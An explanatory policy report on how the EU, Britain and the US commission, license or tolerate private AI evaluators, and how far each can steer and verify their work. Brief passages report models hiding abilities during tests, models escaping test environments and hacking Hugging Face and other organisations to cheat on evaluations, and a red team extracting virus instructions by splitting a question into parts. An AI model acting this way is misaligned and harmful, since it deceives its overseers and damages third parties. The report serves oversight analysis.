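# Government control over privately provided AI evaluation and auditing

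## Ways a government can use a private AI evaluator

Governments rely on private organisations for much of what they know about advanced AI models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. These organisations test what the models can do and check whether the companies that build them keep their promises and obey the law. Some work for a government under contract. Others have a government's approval but are paid by the companies they examine, and many have no tie to a government. The arrangement affects whether a government can choose what the evaluator examines and whether it can find out if the work was done well.

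### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes the steps in building one. Evaluators work out how a model might cause harm, turn that into a question a test can answer, write the tasks and decide how to score them. They also have to draw out abilities that the developer may not know the model has, which is called elicitation, by trying better prompts, connecting the model to software tools or training it further. To test whether a model might help amateurs engineer a pathogen, they can run a human uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a relevant task with the model's help than without it.

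An auditor checks a company or system against a stated standard, law or promise and reports a conclusion. For example, an evaluator may report that a model solved 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, while an auditor may report that the company released the model without running the hacking tests its own safety policy requires. An audit can include evaluations, but an auditor may also work from documents and interviews.

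### Why governments go outside

Governments most often use private evaluators for their expertise. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, asked for comments on AI accountability, respondents said that too few people could do the work and that evaluators lacked data, computing power and money. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) records Anthropic's comment that the people skilled at attacking models to find their weaknesses worked inside private AI labs. Civil-service pay makes it hard for governments to hire them.

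Speed is another reason to use private evaluators. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that public agencies are cautious with taxpayers' money and slow to build up staff in new fields, while private firms can invest in methods that may fail. Several private groups can also repeat each other's tests, which is valuable in a science this young.

Private bodies can also have better access to models than governments do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, states in its *Progress Report* (2026) that, for a risk report, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies use them. A government without legal powers of inspection may be unable to demand the same access. Governments have the advantage in classified work, because some tests for biological or nuclear risks draw on secret data that few private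 bodies are allowed to handle. Thurnherr and colleagues caution against overrating this obstacle, since much biological testing needs no security clearance.

### Deciding, paying and producing

A government that hires outsiders can remain responsible for the result. In *The Changing Shape of Government* (Aman, Savas and colleagues, 2001), a published panel discussion, the privatisation scholar E. S. Savas distinguished producing a service from deciding on it and paying for it. A city, for example, decides how often a street needs sweeping, then uses its own crew or hires a firm. Under contracting, Savas said, government becomes "an articulator of demand, a purchaser of services, a monitor of performance". The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, similarly says that local governments that outsource remain responsible for financing and providing the service while firms or non-profits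 produce and deliver it. CLOSUP, a policy research centre at the University of Michigan, counts planning and monitoring among the functions that US governments keep when they contract work out.

Lester Salamon of Johns Hopkins University, on the same panel, sorted public services by who finances them and who delivers them. An AI test that a ministry buys from a laboratory is publicly financed and privately delivered. An audit that an AI company buys for itself is privately financed and delivered. Salamon's example of this kind of service was day care that parents buy with the help of a tax credit. The government can encourage or require such purchases without being the customer.

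Savas wanted government to do more steering and less rowing. Elliott Sclar, an economist at Columbia University, replied that a person in a rowboat does both. His objection rests on how contracts work. A contract to paint a house is easy to write, because the owner can name the colour and the number of coats, and easy to check, though Sclar would still advise the owner to be nearby while the work is done. A contract for complex work over a long period cannot list every problem in advance, and the cost of supervising it and settling disputes can cancel out the savings. AI evaluation is closer to this second kind of work. A contract signed in January may specify methods that a model released in June makes useless, and the government then needs staff who understand evaluation well enough to rewrite the contract.

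### The arrangements

Testing by civil servants keeps all of this inside government. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests AI models. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the science and technology department, tests the most capable ("frontier") models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that by May 2026 CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that companies were lending it versions with weakened safeguards. But CAISI depends on the companies' goodwill. The Next Web reported that its agreements with them are voluntary, have no basis in statute, and give the government no power to block a release.

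A commissioned evaluator is a private body that a government pays, under a contract or grant, to do work the government specifies. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, buys tests from outside contractors this way.

A licensed or designated evaluator has a government's approval, but the audited company chooses it and usually pays. Where the company does both, the arrangement follows the company-pays model. Recent US laws and bills call a private body approved to assess AI systems or developers an independent verification organisation (IVO), and some of the bills would have the government license IVOs that companies then hire. Similarly, the US Department of Agriculture has for years relied on private and state organisations to certify organic food. Mendelson (2017), a law professor at the University of Michigan, warns in *Supervising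 Outsourcing* that certifiers paid by the businesses they inspect may overlook violations to win more customers. Certifiers also settle policy questions that the written standards leave open. Mendelson doubts that the usual safeguard, an official's power to revoke a bad certifier's accreditation, is enough, because the official may lack the expertise and information to notice bad work and may be under pressure to be lenient.

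A tolerated evaluator works without a government commission or approval. Some evaluators work at an AI company's invitation. Apollo Research (2026), itself an evaluation organisation, reports that several AI companies have voluntarily given some outside evaluators access to models before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations it carried out in partnership with developers, partly to test how third-party evaluation could work. Such invitations can also be formalised, as in the White House accord of 2026, in which AI companies promised to hire outside auditors.

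Other tolerated evaluators test models without the developer's invitation. A university group, for example, can buy an ordinary subscription or download a model that its developer has published. It gets only the access that other users have, which is less than an invited evaluator gets. But it owes the company nothing, whereas an invited evaluator has to worry about being invited back.

Thurnherr and colleagues divide the field differently, by who develops an evaluation:

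- A government institute develops it alone. This protects secrets and keeps the work independent of AI companies, but it is expensive and does little to build up private evaluators.
- A government institute develops it jointly with contracted experts. The institute gains specialist knowledge and can oversee the work easily, at the price of extra coordination.
- An outside organisation develops it independently, with money from a public body, a foundation or an AI company. Outsiders are freer to experiment and to repeat each other's work, but the public body has less control over quality.
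- An AI company develops it. The company has the expertise and can do it cheaply, and it has an obvious interest in a favourable result.

The government-only route corresponds to testing by civil servants, and joint development to commissioned work. Independent development is harder to place. Evaluators funded by public grants and by company grants can share a category if the test is who builds the evaluation, but not if it is how much control the government has. A government that specifies the work it funds has commissioned an evaluator, while it merely tolerates a group funded by a foundation or a company. A public grant that lets researchers choose their topic falls in between, because the government gives very little direction. Companies that test their own models use no outside evaluator, so they fall outside the arrangements described above. The four-way scheme has no category for licensed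 evaluators, although Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that governments consider accrediting evaluators. They also suggest that public bodies negotiate model access for evaluators, so that evaluators depend less on contracts with AI companies.

They expect the best route to vary by test. Their procedure is to identify which actors could develop a given evaluation, considering skills, secrecy, access and cost, and then choose the most suitable of them, considering speed and independence. Under this procedure, government would develop a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, using deep access to the model and possibly classified data. Several funded outsiders would handle an uplift study that uses only public information, perhaps alongside a duty on the companies themselves.

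### Steering and verifying

Government control over a private evaluator has two parts, steering and verifying. Steering means deciding what evaluators examine, by which standard and when, and changing those decisions later. Verifying means checking whether the work was sound without relying on the evaluator's word. The most direct way is a re-check, in which the government or someone it appoints repeats all or part of an audit. Both require some in-house expertise, meaning enough government staff, computing power and model access to run or judge evaluations. NTIA recommended that the US government build the capacity to conduct evaluations itself, in case independent auditors fall short.

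Seven questions bring out how much of each a government has.

1. Who pays? An evaluator that lives on fees from AI companies has a reason to keep them content. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told NTIA that companies may prefer superficial auditors to rigorous ones.
2. Who selects the evaluator? Selection can be separate from payment, since a government could assign the evaluator and send the company the bill.
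3. Who sets the scope? Whoever decides which risks to test, and what score counts as dangerous, is making policy. US procurement rules reserve the making of agency policy for government staff, yet many outsourcing arrangements seem to cross that line, as Mendelson points out.
4. Who secures access? It may come from a law, an agreement or an invitation, and a company that can withdraw access can stop the test.
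5. Who receives the full findings? These include the transcripts and the failed runs as well as the summary.
6. Who can re-check them? A re-check takes the original records, the same version of the model and people who know what to look for.
7. Who can punish bad work? A buyer can withhold payment and a licensing authority can revoke a licence. A tolerated evaluator mostly risks its reputation.

A hypothetical case shows how the answers change. A company is about to release a model, Heron, and a ministry worries that it could guide someone with no laboratory training through growing a dangerous virus. A private biosecurity laboratory can test this by giving 100 volunteers a harmless substitute for the task. Half have Heron and half have only a search engine, and virologists grade the results without knowing which tool each volunteer had. The laboratory could come to run this test in three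 ways.

| Question | The ministry commissions it | The company invites it | Nobody invites it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The ministry | The company or a donor | A donor or the laboratory |
| Who selects the evaluator? | The ministry | The company | The laboratory selects itself |
| Who sets the scope? | The ministry | The company and the laboratory, by negotiation | The laboratory |
| Who secures access? | The ministry, if a law or agreement lets it | The company grants it | The laboratory buys a subscription after release |
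| Who receives the full findings? | The ministry | The company and the laboratory | The laboratory, which may publish them |
| Who can re-check them? | The ministry, if it has the staff and can use Heron | The company, and others only with its consent | Anyone with a subscription, if the laboratory publishes its methods |
| Who can punish bad work? | The ministry, through the contract | The company, by not inviting the laboratory again | Critics, by damaging its reputation |

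If the company gives Heron the ability to search scientific papers halfway through the test, the ministry can order its contracted laboratory to start again with the new version, provided the contract allows changes or the ministry finds more money. A laboratory invited by the company can only ask to test the new version, and the ministry may not hear of the test until the company publishes a summary. An uninvited laboratory can test the new feature once customers have it, when anyone who wants to misuse Heron has it too, but it can publish a bad result without the company's permission.

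Commissioning a test does not guarantee access to the model, because the ministry's contract binds the laboratory but not the company that owns Heron. Unless a law or a separate agreement requires the company to give the laboratory access, the ministry may pay for a test that nobody can run before release.

A government can also steer an evaluation without being able to verify its result. Suppose the ministry chose the laboratory, the risk and the deadline, and the laboratory reports that Heron gave the volunteers no advantage. The report is honest but wrong, because the laboratory wrote clumsy instructions for the volunteers, Heron refused most of their requests, and slightly different wording would have got full answers. Nobody at the ministry is trained to interpret the transcripts, and the ministry has no access to Heron to repeat the test. A model can also mislead careful evaluators.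 Thurnherr and colleagues cite research in which models hid particular abilities during tests when prompted or trained to do so.

A government may be able to verify an evaluator's work almost completely but have no control over what it studies. For example, a university group might, without being asked, test a freely downloadable model's skill at cyberattacks and publish the tasks, the code and every transcript. Government engineers could then rerun the test within a week and find a scoring error that had doubled the model's success rate. But if the ministry also wanted to know what the model could do with biological viruses, it could not make the group study that.

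A government can partly judge in advance how hard such checking will be. Thurnherr and colleagues say the difficulty depends on how well the developers document their work, whether they follow existing standards and whether other researchers have repeated the test. When an evaluator's interests differ from the public's, they say a government should ask beforehand whether it could detect an evaluation that does not work, and how long that would take.

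## European Union: the Commission buys tests from outside contractors

The European Commission pays outside contractors to help it enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document them and respect copyright. Providers of the most capable models have further duties because these models may carry systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In 2025 the Commission issued a tender, "Technical Assistance for AI Safety" (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032), to buy expertise for its AI Office.

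### What the tender buys

The Future of Life Institute reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* that the tender was worth €9.08 million. The Commission split it into six lots, and bidders could compete for each separately.

| Lot | Subject | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offence, such as finding security holes or writing hacking tools | €2 million |
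| 3 | Loss of control over models that deceive people or act too independently | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing models that act as agents | €1.08 million |

According to the tender notice, the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, contractors on the five risk lots have similar tasks:

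- They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause a given harm, and at what threshold a test result becomes a concern.
- They build new evaluation tools and fit existing public evaluations into the same framework.
- They write a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments.
- They carry out complex evaluations on request, including uplift studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.
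- They brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and ways of drawing out hidden abilities.

Through Lot 6, the Commission buys the software, cloud support and methods for testing agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser.

The on-request evaluations help the Commission direct the testing. If a new model appears halfway through the contract, the AI Office can request a test of it without running another tender. The thresholds are more sensitive because setting them is a policy decision. The AI Office takes part in the workshops, but it decides the thresholds itself only if its staff know enough to disagree with the contractor.

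The notice also requires the new tools to be "private to the Commission". Secrecy protects a test because once its questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, or a company can tune the model to pass. The contractor also cannot sell a private test to an AI company. But university researchers cannot repeat a secret test and find its mistakes, so the Commission has to check the tools itself or ask someone it trusts.

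### The winners

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) lists two partners, SecureBio for biological threats and SaferAI for risk modelling, and three subcontractors: GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. Over three years, the consortium will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, and test whether AI could give bad actors more CBRN capability. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on Lot 4, where it will red-team models for harmful manipulation.

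SecureBio (2026) says that for its share of the work, it will adapt tests it already has, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for biological threats that existing tests miss. It will also measure how well human experts do on the same tasks, since a model's score on a virology test means little without that comparison.

Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, won the work on sociotechnical risks. Its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists the firm's collaborators as TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Their duties include developing a risk-modelling method and a technical compliance toolkit, writing regular risk reports and carrying out ad hoc evaluations. The project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028.

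### The legal powers behind the contracts

Since these contracts do not bind AI companies, the Commission relies on three articles of the AI Act for its powers over them.

Article 89 covers monitoring. It also gives businesses that build on another company's model the right to complain to the AI Office about that company, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

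Under *Article 92*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents it has requested from the company do not show whether the company complies. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of outside experts. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the evaluation and may demand access to the model, including its source code.

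Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a company to comply with its duties, add safeguards or restrict the model's availability. It can also have a model withdrawn or recalled, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian news article that draws on Politico. A company that refuses access or ignores an order risks a fine under Article 101 of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

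The Commission settled the practical details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August. The Commission can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can set minimum speeds so that a company cannot slow down a test. It can also make the company switch off logging. This matters for the private tools, because a company that hosts its own model could otherwise read every question the evaluators put to it.

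Under the regulation, the Commission can find experts by publishing a call and keeping a standing list, appointing members of the scientific panel directly, or using public procurement. Procurement could cover firms hired through a tender like this one, although the Commission chose FAR.AI and Technopolis before it adopted the rules. Each expert has to declare its interests and keep the company's secrets. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, large online platforms hire their own auditors.

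### From a test result to a decision

Suppose the FAR.AI consortium tests Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier example, after its release in Europe. By splitting a question into harmless-looking parts, the red team gets Heron to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The finding could then go through these steps:

1. The consortium reports it to the AI Office, using the agreed template and threshold.
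2. Officials decide whether they believe it. They can demand the company's own test records under Article 91, or start what the Act calls a structured dialogue about its testing and safeguards.
3. If they want to go further, they consult the Board and open an evaluation. The Commission then adopts a decision that tells the company what access to give, why and by when.
4. The Commission appoints experts, perhaps from the same consortium, to repeat the test with deeper access. The company can object to an expert, but has no veto.
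5. If the result holds up, the Commission asks the company to repair the safeguards or restrict the model. In an urgent case it can order interim measures on a first showing of a breach, including keeping a model off the market.
6. To impose a fine, the Commission sends the company preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages. The company can challenge the final decision at the EU's Court of Justice.

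The contractor reports the finding and may do the testing in the fourth step. It cannot demand documents, compel access, order a repair or fine anyone. If officials do not act on its report, it cannot take the case further, and an appointed expert's duty of confidentiality limits what it could tell the press.

This rightly keeps the decisions with public officials. But it depends heavily on the second step, where an official who cannot judge a transcript may dismiss a sound finding or pursue a bad one.

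### What a contract cannot specify

*The Proper Scope of Government*, a 1997 paper by the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, explains why some services are risky to contract out, using prisons as its main example. A government can write the number of cells and meals into a contract, but it cannot fully describe how guards should treat prisoners. A private operator that keeps whatever it saves has a reason to hire cheaper, less well-trained guards. Prisoners may then suffer more violence even though the operator has not breached the contract.

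In their model, a provider puts effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*. The best level of effort for society is where the savings from one more unit, minus the quality lost, equal the cost of that unit: *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*. A contractor on a fixed price keeps the savings and does not bear the loss of quality, so it goes past that point and stops only when *c′(e) = 1*.

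In the model, contractors also have more reason than civil servants to look for ways to improve the service. A contractor that finds one can bargain for a share of the benefit (half, in the model), while a civil servant can expect less. The case for keeping a service in-house is therefore strongest where hidden cost-cutting does a lot of damage and new ideas matter little. Contracting does better where competition or a good contract limits the damage and innovation is valuable.

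The Commission can specify some parts of an AI evaluation in a contract, such as how many workshops and briefings it wants, how fast the Lot 6 software should run and how many virologists should take a test for comparison. It cannot specify how hard or how cleverly a red team should try. Suppose it pays a fixed price for a red-teaming exercise that costs the contractor €20,000 a week. If the team finds nothing in two weeks and stops instead of continuing for six, the contractor saves €80,000. In either case, the contractor reports that it could not get dangerous help from the model. The Commission could require six weeks of work, but it could not require the team to have good ideas. Much the same is true of choosing realistic threat scenarios and admitting that a result is uncertain.

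The problem may be milder here than in prisons. FAR.AI is a non-profit, so it has no shareholders to keep the savings, though it could still move its best people to other projects. Evaluation methods also go out of date quickly, which makes a contractor's new ideas more valuable. The Commission could also check effort indirectly, by having a second team repeat a sample of the tests or by giving a contractor a model with a known weakness to see whether the red team finds it. Both checks take staff time and money, and the entire budget for CBRN risks is €1.8 million over three years.

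### Contractors with other clients

Few groups can do this work, and the good ones tend to have several clients. FAR.AI mentions in *From Discovery to Deployment* that it red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-5 and worked with Britain's AISI and a US government-run consortium on AI safety. SecureBio also has a contract from CAISI, the US testing centre.

Ties to AI companies are the greater worry. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the company under examination, or with any other model provider, over at least the previous 12 months. It also considers shared owners, managers, staff and resources. So if OpenAI paid for FAR.AI's tests of GPT-5, the contract could count against FAR.AI even in an evaluation of a Google model. If FAR.AI did the tests without a contract, the part of the rule about contracts would not apply.

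The rule does not automatically exclude anyone. Some discretion seems sensible, because a strict ban might leave the Commission with evaluators who have no inside experience of frontier models. But the contractor's independence then depends on the judgement of officials who also need its skills.

The same list does not include work for other governments. SecureBio's work for CAISI probably helps the Commission more than it hurts, because SecureBio can apply what it learned on one contract to the other. But it also raises a concern about secrecy, because the same people will know both the Commission's and the US government's private biological tests.

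Contractors can also have their own policy views and past involvement with the Act. Technopolis helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, and now builds tools to support the Act's enforcement. Technopolis may be slow to notice gaps in its own earlier work. SaferAI campaigns on enforcement while it works on the CBRN lot. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, urging the Commission to use its powers "actively and early". An AI company that wanted to discredit an unwelcome result would quote that line. The best reply would be to repeat the test with people from outside the consortium.

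### When the contracts end

At the end of 2028 the Commission should have a set of private tests, risk models with thresholds, a standard procedure and software for running evaluations. Its own staff or a new contractor could use these on later models. The "private" label determines who may use the new tests, but the right to modify and reuse the code depends on each contract. The Commission has no exclusive right to existing tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio had before it won the contract.

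The contractors keep the expertise needed to update the tests. A test from 2026 may be too easy for the models of 2029, and the people who know how to make it harder will work for FAR.AI or SecureBio. These contractors would therefore have a large advantage in the next tender, and the Commission might have little choice. However, the implementing regulation encourages some rotation, because the Commission has to consider an expert's previous appointments when it judges the expert's independence. Rotation would also mean losing people who know the tools.

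### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information the same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he may well have seen the requests.

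Accounts also differ on what the AI Office asked. According to Mondaq, one set of requests dealt with safety, security and the use of independent external evaluations, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead reports that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, sent replies about safety and security. The accounts may differ because, according to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties.

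In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing (AP, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). By October, the AI Office was investigating both companies (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

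Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that are not yet on the market. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises New York Times reporting that this exclusion made it unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face breach. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the exclusion is broad, the Commission may have to wait for a model's release before it can compel access, and its contractors' tests would then come too late to prevent the first harm.

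The AI Office has also begun to look at the evaluators that AI companies hire. In July 2026, it and experts from 19 organisations discussed a plan to score these evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In November, it announced a workshop on "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. One question in the Commission's *Call for participants* is whether a regulator such as the AI Office could grade embedded evaluators. Official grades would make them more like licensed evaluators.

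### The AI Office's staff

A small team does all of this work. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* puts the AI Office at about 145 people, with roughly 35 working on the most powerful models. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and tportal counted 37. Uuk, again citing the New York Times, gave about 40 in the autumn. AP reported in July that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. AP may have been describing the existing unit, since adding 38 people would have roughly doubled it and the later count shows no such increase.

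EU salary scales have slowed hiring. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience as an EU official, but no direct background in AI safety, according to tportal. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement falls short of what he would like.

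The AI Office can also get outside help from people other than its contractors. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the office appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, and that the scientific panel has 60 members. Under the panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, the Commission pays the experts for work it requests, and they must be independent of AI providers. Because the Commission can appoint panel members to an evaluation without a tender, they are the obvious people to re-check a contractor's work. They would still need time, computing power and access to the model, and an official would have to see a reason to ask them.

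## Britain and the United States: public institutes that test models and buy in help

Britain and the United States each have a public institute that tests frontier models with its own scientists and buys some outside help. Neither institute can make a company hand over a model. The European Commission, by contrast, can compel access to a model but relies on contractors for much of the testing.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

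The AI Security Institute (AISI) was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when a new government moved it to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models. AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year and its technical staff at more than 100. It also has priority access to public computing power. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is almost two years' funding at the current rate.

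Some of AISI's leaders come from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI and now also advises the prime minister on AI. Between them, the chief scientist and the research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. People with this background know where a company's own testers are likely to have missed something. Their past employment could also raise doubts about their independence, much as past clients do for a contractor.

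AISI's staff test the most powerful models before companies release them. The best public evidence of their skill comes from the companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI, its American counterpart. This may reflect a difference in skill, but companies decide what goes into these documents. CAISI may have found weaknesses that the companies left out or that the US government keeps secret.

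All this testing depends on the companies' consent, because AISI has no direct regulatory powers. If it finds a serious flaw, it can tell the company, ministers and bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, but it cannot order a repair or delay a release.

Parliament has had some trouble overseeing AISI. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained in a letter that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had received no confirmation for almost two months. AISI then offered a date during a parliamentary recess.

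### Two British contracts

In July 2025 DSIT hired Rethink Priorities UK, the British arm of a think tank, as AISI's research and evaluations partner, to work on models' hacking skills and their ability to carry out tasks without supervision. The official award notice, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), records 18 bids, 13 from small or medium-sized organisations. DSIT initially estimated the contract's value at £2.5 million, but the total came to £5 million, and the notice gives no reason for the increase.

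The department used RM6200, a government list of AI suppliers that qualified firms can apply to join, instead of advertising this contract to the whole market. Quality counted for 70 per cent of a bid's score, price for 20 per cent and social value (benefits such as training and local jobs) for 10 per cent. One common formula gives the cheapest bid all 20 points for price and a bid costing twice as much 10 points. If the department used that formula and the two bids had equal scores for social value, the more expensive one would win if it scored more than 10 points higher on quality.

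Such a scoring system works only if the people who award the points for quality can tell a good plan for testing hacking skills from a bad plan that reads well. AISI's staff can do this because some of them run such tests themselves. A ministry without such staff would have to rely on the bidders' reputations or give more weight to price, which anyone can compare.

The notice describes the work broadly, as research and evaluations to support decision-makers on AI security risks. If the contract is equally broad, AISI can redirect its partner when a new model appears. But if the work is poor, AISI would have few precise terms to cite, so it would need its own experts to argue that the partner should do better.

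The second contract was for a review of AISI's methods for assessing risk. DSIT's *Justification* (2025), published in October, records one bid, from SaferAI in Paris, for £63,542.92, about an eightieth of the value of the July contract. The department awarded SaferAI the contract without a call for competition, and its only explanation was an "absence of competition for technical reason".

SaferAI may have been the only suitable reviewer, since it specialises in this field and handles risk modelling for the European Commission's CBRN consortium. A full competition for such a small contract might also have cost more than it saved. But the notice does not specify which skill the other candidates lacked, and 18 organisations had bid for AISI's cyber work three months earlier.

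The department could compare plans and prices across 18 bids and reject any bidder whose terms it disliked, but when SaferAI was the only bidder, it could only accept the bid, negotiate or go without a review. Having more bidders helps most before the contract is signed. Replacing a partner after work has started takes months even if 17 others wanted the job, so AISI still has to notice poor work early.

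AISI was unusually well placed to judge the review because its staff know their own methods better than any outsider and would notice if SaferAI had misunderstood how they estimate risk. But they also had a reason to prefer a lenient reviewer. The department responsible for AISI selected and paid SaferAI, which creates the same conflict of interest as when a company pays its own auditor. A parliamentary committee or the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, could commission the next review instead.

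AISI also supports outside researchers through grants. A programme announced in March 2025 invited researchers and non-profits worldwide to propose solutions to security problems (DSIT, 2025). Through the Alignment Project, AISI and its partners are providing £27 million for 60 projects on making AI systems behave as intended. AISI chooses which proposals to fund, but the applicants write them, so it has less control over this work than it would have over a contract whose tasks it set itself.

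### The American centre

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". It did most of its work to date under the earlier name.

Congress has given CAISI $10 million in each of the past three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. By that count, Britain's AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI. It also has more than three times the staff. CAISI does have respected experts, including Paul Christiano, who once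 led OpenAI's work on aligning models.

CAISI struggles to hire more experts on government pay. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology official, told Congress in July 2026 that he wanted CAISI to recruit experts for "tours of duty", or temporary spells in government. This would bring in up-to-date skills, but if experts keep leaving, their successors may not know why a test was designed in a certain way.

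Recruits from AI companies also risk being removed over ties to their former employers. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. The head of NIST now runs the centre as well.

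In June the White House also restricted what CAISI could publish. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop issuing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. Testing continued internally, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. In November the centre was still not publishing research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Critics fear the White House will soften or bury unwelcome findings. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

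CAISI gets models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Government evaluators can test these companies' models before and after release, including in classified settings (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Experts from other agencies can take part through a joint task force.

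Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, doubts that this makes CAISI independent, because the centre describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Hatheway acknowledges that the tests may still be rigorous. The agreements affect which tests CAISI can run more than how well it runs them.

CAISI also buys in specialist work, such as biological evaluations from SecureBio. SecureBio announced the contract without giving the price or saying whether anyone else bid. Outsiders can therefore learn less about it than about the British contracts, for which official notices at least record the bids and the sums.

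### Scale AI: approval without a commission

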